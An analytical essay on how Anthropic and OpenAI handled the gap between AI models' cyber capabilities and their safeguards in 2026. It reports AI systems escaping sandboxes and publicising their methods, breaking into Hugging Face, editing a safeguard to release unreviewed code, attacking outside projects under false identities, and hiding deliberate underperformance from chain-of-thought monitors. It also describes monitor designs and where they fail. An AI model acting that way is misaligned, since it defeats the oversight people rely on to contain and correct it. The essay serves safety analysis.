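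Anthropic responded to the greater capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview by keeping the model from the public. It gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026, the day its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. It first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. Anthropic had not done such a check before wide internal use of earlier models.

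In further tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it also completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. However, it failed in a simulation of industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model safely.

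On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations that maintain important software received access, on the condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic gave its partners weaker cyber safeguards than it planned for the public. Its cyber classifiers monitored for suspicious requests but did not block them, because blocking would have hindered the defenders. For later models on general release, it planned to block prohibited uses and, in most cases, high-risk dual uses. Its biology classifiers did block requests, and it considered its biology protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3.

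Anthropic gave Claude Mythos's cyber abilities as the main reason for holding the model back. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, emphasises the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic's statements suggest that missing safeguards may have been a reason too. The company wrote that it would learn from the model while it developed "the necessary safeguards" for later releases. On 2 June, it stated more explicitly in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general access to such abilities would need highly robust safeguards that no developer, to its knowledge, had yet built.

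So the lack of safeguards was one reason for the delay, although no written rule required Anthropic to wait. Its new policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and the company said the policy had not dictated the decision. This is encouraging because it means a developer might delay a profitable release even when it doesn't have to. But without a threshold, Anthropic had not told the public in advance which safeguards would be enough to end the delay.

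### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, seven days after it said that the necessary safeguards did not exist. On the same day, it gave the partners who already had Mythos Preview a new version, Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some safeguards for Mythos 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 largely because it felt "more confident" about its safeguards, according to Dianne Na Penn, a product head at the company, quoted in Fortune (2026). Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

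Anthropic took more than seven days to build these safeguards. During the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. It also changed what the safeguards had to do. On 2 June, it described safeguards precise enough to give the public powerful cyber abilities while stopping attackers, but for Fable 5 it mostly blocked those abilities for everyone.

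The company deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a much larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. When a classifier blocked a request in a high-risk area, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead, so customers could still use Fable 5 for most other work. Legitimate security researchers faced the same limits unless they belonged to the small group of trusted partners with access to Mythos 5.

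Blocking so broadly is a good way to handle a lag, because a crude safeguard is quicker to build than a precise one. But Fable 5's underlying model still has the dangerous abilities, so if somebody finds a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards, every user who learns the method may gain much of what Anthropic reserved for its partners. A separately trained model without those abilities would not have this weakness, but leaving them out while keeping the model good at ordinary programming might be difficult.

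### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because of a US government order, not because its own tests had found a problem. The order, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the Department of Commerce, placed the models under export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, and it suspended access for all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality immediately.

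The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

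Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June, some American organisations received permission to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access the next day.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, the Amazon method gave attackers very little they did not already have, but the company had a clear interest in saying so. Anthropic also reported that the US government's CAISI considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That makes its account more credible, but the evidence comes from Anthropic's announcement.

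The repair came within the "days to weeks" that Anthropic had in 2025 set itself for new jailbreaks, but the new classifier blocked ordinary programming requests more often. Anthropic also lacked a working nationality check, which could have let it keep the models available to Americans, including defenders of important systems, during the suspension. Companies need to build identity checks, like other safeguards, before an emergency.

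Developers and governments also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under its proposal, a jailbreak is more serious if it:

- gives attackers abilities they can't get from existing tools
- works for many kinds of attack
- takes little skill or effort to use
- is easy for other people to find.

A scale like this could prevent a minor flaw from causing a worldwide suspension. It would be more useful if the developers agreed in advance how serious a flaw must be before they withdraw a model.

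### What restricted access prevents

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview prevented the most obvious danger, that any paying customer could use the model to attack computers. It also gave defenders a head start. By 2 June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, an average of about 180 a day since the announcement.

But a vulnerability is dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic found that checking, reporting and fixing vulnerabilities had become the slowest part of the work. Restricted access therefore improves safety less than one would expect from the number of vulnerabilities found. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards.

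The restriction also left out most defenders. On 2 June, Anthropic expanded the programme by about 150 organisations, to roughly 200, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the strongest cyber tools. OpenAI had instead let ordinary customers use GPT-5.3-Codex while it monitored for misuse. OpenAI's approach helps more defenders sooner, but it requires safeguards that already work fairly well. Anthropic's approach suited Mythos Preview better, given what the model could do and how few safeguards the company had ready to stop an attacker.

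### What it leaves open

A small group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group communicated on a private Discord channel, guessed the model's web address and entered through a contractor's systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that one member worked for a contractor and that the group still had access. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

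The group could use the model but is not known to have stolen its weights. Its access was still a serious failure, because the safeguard consisted mainly of choosing who could use the model. The risk grows with each new partner. Suppose each partner has an independent 1% chance each month of letting an outsider in (an invented figure). With 50 partners, the chance of at least one breach in a month is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200, it is about 87%.

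Approved users can also misuse the model. Anthropic's cyber classifiers did not block partners, so a dishonest employee at a partner could have received a working exploit before anyone reviewed the conversation. OpenAI accepts that its vetting may let some malicious users through. Monitoring may discourage them, but it can't undo an attack they have already carried out.

Restricting which customers can use a model, like withdrawing it, leaves the weights open to theft and does not reduce the risk from the developer's own use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before its partners did. In one test, researchers told an early version to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the person in charge. It did, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic says that the most serious incidents of this kind involved early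 versions, which had not yet been through some of its most effective training, but limits on customers could not have protected the employees who used those versions.

### How much time it bought

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the Mythos Preview announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | −42 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access for about 50 partners | 0 |
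| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | 56 |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5 and partners get Mythos 5 | 63 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models | 66 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 85 |

The public got access to a model of this class nine weeks after the announcement and 15 weeks after the first wide use of one inside Anthropic. The 15 weeks roughly match the four months for which Amodei later said the company had held Mythos back. In that time, Anthropic finished classifiers good enough to let it sell the model's other abilities.

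The wait for the cyber abilities themselves has been much longer. Anthropic needed nine weeks to release a model that blocks most dangerous cyber requests. In late November 2026, 33 weeks after the announcement, it still used vetting to separate defenders from attackers and offered the newest version, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to organisations that passed. The public version, Fable 5.2, used the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic had expanded its verification programmes so that more security teams could apply, but it had not released a version that gave everyone those abilities.

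## The Critical cyber threshold and OpenAI's pauses from August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level, and began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The release began 27 days after the announcement and only seven months after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level in cybersecurity.

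OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) counts a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

### Why a late safeguard stops research

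For a Critical model, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, so a lag stops research as well as release.

Developers now train their best models largely by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Many of these tasks involve running code, so a model that is good at breaking into computers has access to some long before customers can use it. Even without a malicious user, it may attack other systems because that is the easiest way to get a high score.

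In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models carrying out long tasks with tools) did something similar during a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says Astra was not involved. OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

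If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but was not using them on its own research. Its internal monitoring covered coding agents and the largest training runs, but not every job in which a model used tools. OpenAI had known since at least February that its monitoring of internal use was too weak for the formal report its framework requires.

OpenAI then stopped work in several stages.

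| Start of pause | Cause | What stopped | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Hugging Face incident | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | A limited form fairly quickly, the rest job by job |
| After the July incident | Hugging Face incident | RL training of the latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| 7 August | Possible Critical level | Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Many jobs still paused on 18 August |
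| By 18 August | Both | The largest planned frontier RL run | 28 August |
| 20 September | A research model reached the internet | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 1 October |

The lag therefore ended separately for each job, when engineers had moved it to a system that met the new requirements. A pause like this can also delay the safeguards themselves, because researchers need the model to test monitors and study its behavior. OpenAI sensibly moved its safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

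### What OpenAI built in 27 days

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after a few days of evaluations, and published it the next day. The time managers took to decide, *k* in the formula for the ready date, was therefore close to zero. The announcement listed stricter controls, and OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not meet them.

It is unclear whether this was all the framework required. In April 2025, OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified the safeguards. If the list of 7 August was that specification, OpenAI kept its promise, but it wrote the list 479 days later, just when it needed it. An earlier specification would have given engineers a much better chance to prepare. By 18 August, OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

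| Purpose | Already in use | Added for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Stop users from misusing the model | Training to refuse, classifiers, detectors that read the model's internal activity, account bans | Stronger training against jailbreaks, stricter refusals and wider monitoring for high-risk accounts |
| Stop the model from acting without permission | Monitoring of coding agents and large training runs inside OpenAI | Monitoring of all internal tool use, similar monitoring for customers, alignment tests before internal use |
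| Protect the weights and research systems | Access controls, limits on outgoing data | Encrypted checkpoints, stricter isolation from the internet and between jobs |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new internal monitoring, which works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the job unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

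OpenAI aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes of the first detection, so a dangerous job might run for about an hour before anyone stops it. That is probably fast enough to interrupt a model still looking for a flaw, but too slow if it already has a working exploit.

The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A cluster that could previously do 100 units of this work can now do about 83. A developer that budgets only for the engineering will underestimate the cost of such a safeguard.

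These safeguards took longer than 27 days to build. OpenAI had introduced the internal-activity detectors with GPT-5.6, an earlier family of models. It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks while making the model, and it describes some of the alignment work as long-running. It had begun isolating its research systems after the Hugging Face incident, and only because of that break-in. OpenAI could finish in under four weeks mainly because *p*, the work already done, was large.

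### Was Astra really Critical?

The most direct evidence comes from two trials in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company's experts gave Astra standard tools, up to 64 helper agents, and the source code of a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the other trial, Astra took at most 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

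Irregular, an outside company, found more limited abilities. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

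OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra was still only High, because the definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems and the two expert trials covered one browser and one operating system. It chose the stricter level even though this meant more work and delay. OpenAI deserves credit for that choice, which makes it less likely that the company was looking for a way around its own rules.

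Another test shows why Astra's own training needed protection. OpenAI gave the model 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses inside its research systems, including programs that control internet access. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI does not rely on any of these programs alone, but a developer that contains a model with several layers of software should now expect the model to get through some of those layers.

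### What the public version leaves out

Like Anthropic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI released one model with two levels of safeguards. It gave a small group of testers first access to the strongest cyber abilities and planned to extend access to vetted defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit proving that a flaw was real, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission against themselves, the completion rates were 7.4% and 76.9%.

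Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

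### The evidence that the safeguards were enough

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the release and the company's leaders approved it, using an internal report that OpenAI published in summary. The evidence on misuse by customers is much better than the evidence on unauthorised actions by the model.

On a set of difficult cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests without classifiers, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise them. Four private red-teaming companies attacked the model with its safeguards in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it added mitigations. This is a clear improvement on GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI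 released with known universal jailbreaks unfixed.

To test whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI added a second, easier target to the infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model. Its monitor flagged 34 seriously misaligned actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34 cases, a safeguard blocked Astra from releasing unreviewed code, so Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception.

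The UK's AISI got a more worrying result from a pre-release version of Astra. It put the model in simulated cyber challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise. It created false identities, built trust with useful contributions and then submitted malicious code. Other AI models simulated all the responses, so nobody was harmed. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly.

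According to OpenAI, AISI switched off the cyber classifiers in an earlier exercise with GPT-5.6 Sol to measure the model's underlying capability. If AISI did the same with Astra, its results describe the underlying model rather than the product customers use.

Either way, the results are very relevant to OpenAI's research, where models often run before they have finished safety training. Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's own test, but the results suggest that it would not show the same restraint in every similar situation.

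Astra's awareness of being tested makes all of these results harder to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% and 50.6% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. AISI did not know whether Astra attacked outside targets only because it believed they were simulated. That belief would not be much of a safeguard, because in earlier incidents models from other companies had wrongly described a real environment as simulated.

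Another weakness of the monitors is that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When researchers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time and Astra in fewer than 11% of cases. Monitors that could also see the model's actions still caught every attack on the planted targets.

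So the monitoring catches break-ins well but deliberate underperformance poorly. This matters because developers use test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Astra hid its ability only when researchers told it to, but a future model that did so on its own could delay the warning that every other step depends on.

Outside testers also had little time. Apollo had three days, and AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra during long tasks. Waiting another two or three weeks for those results would have been worthwhile. OpenAI's decision to release the restricted public version looks reasonable, given how well that version resisted jailbreaks, but the company was much less able to show that it could contain models like Astra in its own laboratories.

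### The September pause

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its large training run because the new security requirements were in place. Twenty-three days later, it paused RL training and internal use of its frontier models because one of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

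The break-out was minor compared with the Hugging Face attack, but it showed that the August controls were not enough. OpenAI had switched on a safeguard that did not yet fully work. The lag for Astra therefore depends on which safeguards are counted. OpenAI considered the model ready for the public 27 days after 7 August, but did not consider its training systems safe enough to use again until 1 October, 55 days after 7 August.

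OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the main change as building an "offline world" for training and evaluation. Before the restart, teams of OpenAI's strongest models tried to break out of it. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. They used these to break out of sandboxes, move between systems and connect to the internet. Some also exchanged messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

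OpenAI says it made the necessary fixes and improved its ability to monitor and shut down jobs. Its main reassurance, reported by the Tribune, is that the tests revealed no way to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. This claim is fairly weak because it doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, and Critical models are good at difficult exploits.

The red-teaming still gave OpenAI a much better basis for restarting than it had in August, because the attackers were about as capable as the models OpenAI had to contain. But outsiders heard about it 22 days after training resumed, too late to question the decision.

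On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

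As of December 2026, these October accounts are the main public evidence on the restart. They say RL training and internal use of frontier models have resumed, but not what happened to the smaller experimental runs that OpenAI was still holding back on 1 September.

They also do not mention GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Better isolation would not solve this problem. OpenAI can train such a model in a sealed environment, but customers want to connect it to their email, files and websites, where it has to behave well without that isolation.

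### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL training run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, like the one Google's staff wrote for Deep Think. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases come from safety-critical industries.

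*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

A simple example shows what a safety case might add. Suppose a developer claims that no model in a certain training run can reach the internet and cause serious harm. It might divide this into three smaller claims and give evidence for each:

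- The training environment has no usable route to the internet. Capable attackers have tried to escape and failed.
- If a model finds a route anyway, monitors will notice. Tests show how often they catch models that try to hide.
- Staff can stop the run before the model does much damage. Drills show how long this takes.

OpenAI would have struggled to support the first claim in August, as the September incident later showed. Astra's control over its chain of thought weakens the second claim. Writing out the argument would have made both weaknesses harder to miss before restarting a large run, though it would not have fixed them.

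Unlike a finished product, a model in training becomes more capable after testers first examine it, so the safeguards have to be strong enough for a model that does not exist yet. A developer would need a safety buffer, as in the early policies, and would have to renew the argument at several points during the training run. Each renewal would add to *k*, and if one failed, the developer's expensive cluster would sit idle.

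OpenAI's proposal covers technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, and the company is working on a framework to codify them. For now it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It resumed training three days after publishing the proposal, and news reports on the restart describe tests and repairs but no safety case. The proposal would be worth much more with a named outside reviewer and a rule that training stays paused until the reviewer is satisfied, because otherwise OpenAI would still be assessing its own work, even if more systematically.

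### Would OpenAI have stopped without the incidents?

On a favourable reading, the events of August and September show that a developer will wait for its safeguards. OpenAI held up its most valuable research, permanently gave up some computing power and classified Astra at a level that an outside tester's results did not clearly support. It did this while competitors continued to release models. The pause of 7 August is the best example, because OpenAI stopped work on a model that had caused no incident.

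The less favourable reading is that OpenAI acted only after its models had escaped. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the slowdown to the model that escaped its sandbox, and OpenAI gives the Hugging Face incident as one of its two reasons. The two-week training pause followed that incident, and the September pause followed another. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the two incidents were part of a wider problem.

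The second reading explains the timing better. OpenAI knew in February that its internal monitoring was inadequate, but kept training more capable models for five months before the attack on Hugging Face forced it to act. Its framework already required security for High models during development, but this did not prevent the attack. Even the pause of 7 August came while OpenAI was already rebuilding its research systems, which made it easier to set strict requirements and meet them within weeks.

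The first reading is still partly right. OpenAI stopped a wide range of work and looked for other flaws, whereas some companies might have fixed only the flaw the agents used and carried on. But OpenAI has shown only that it will wait for weeks. It mostly needed to make wider use of tools it already had, such as monitoring and isolation, so it could expect a short delay. Nobody knows whether it would wait a year for a safeguard it did not know how to build.

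GPT-6.1 Astra may provide a better test case. If the reports are correct, OpenAI held it back before any customer could use it, because of the company's own test results. But OpenAI did so within about a week of the September incident, when a release would have been hard to defend. It will be more informative to see whether OpenAI still holds the model back after several quiet months if the test results have not improved.
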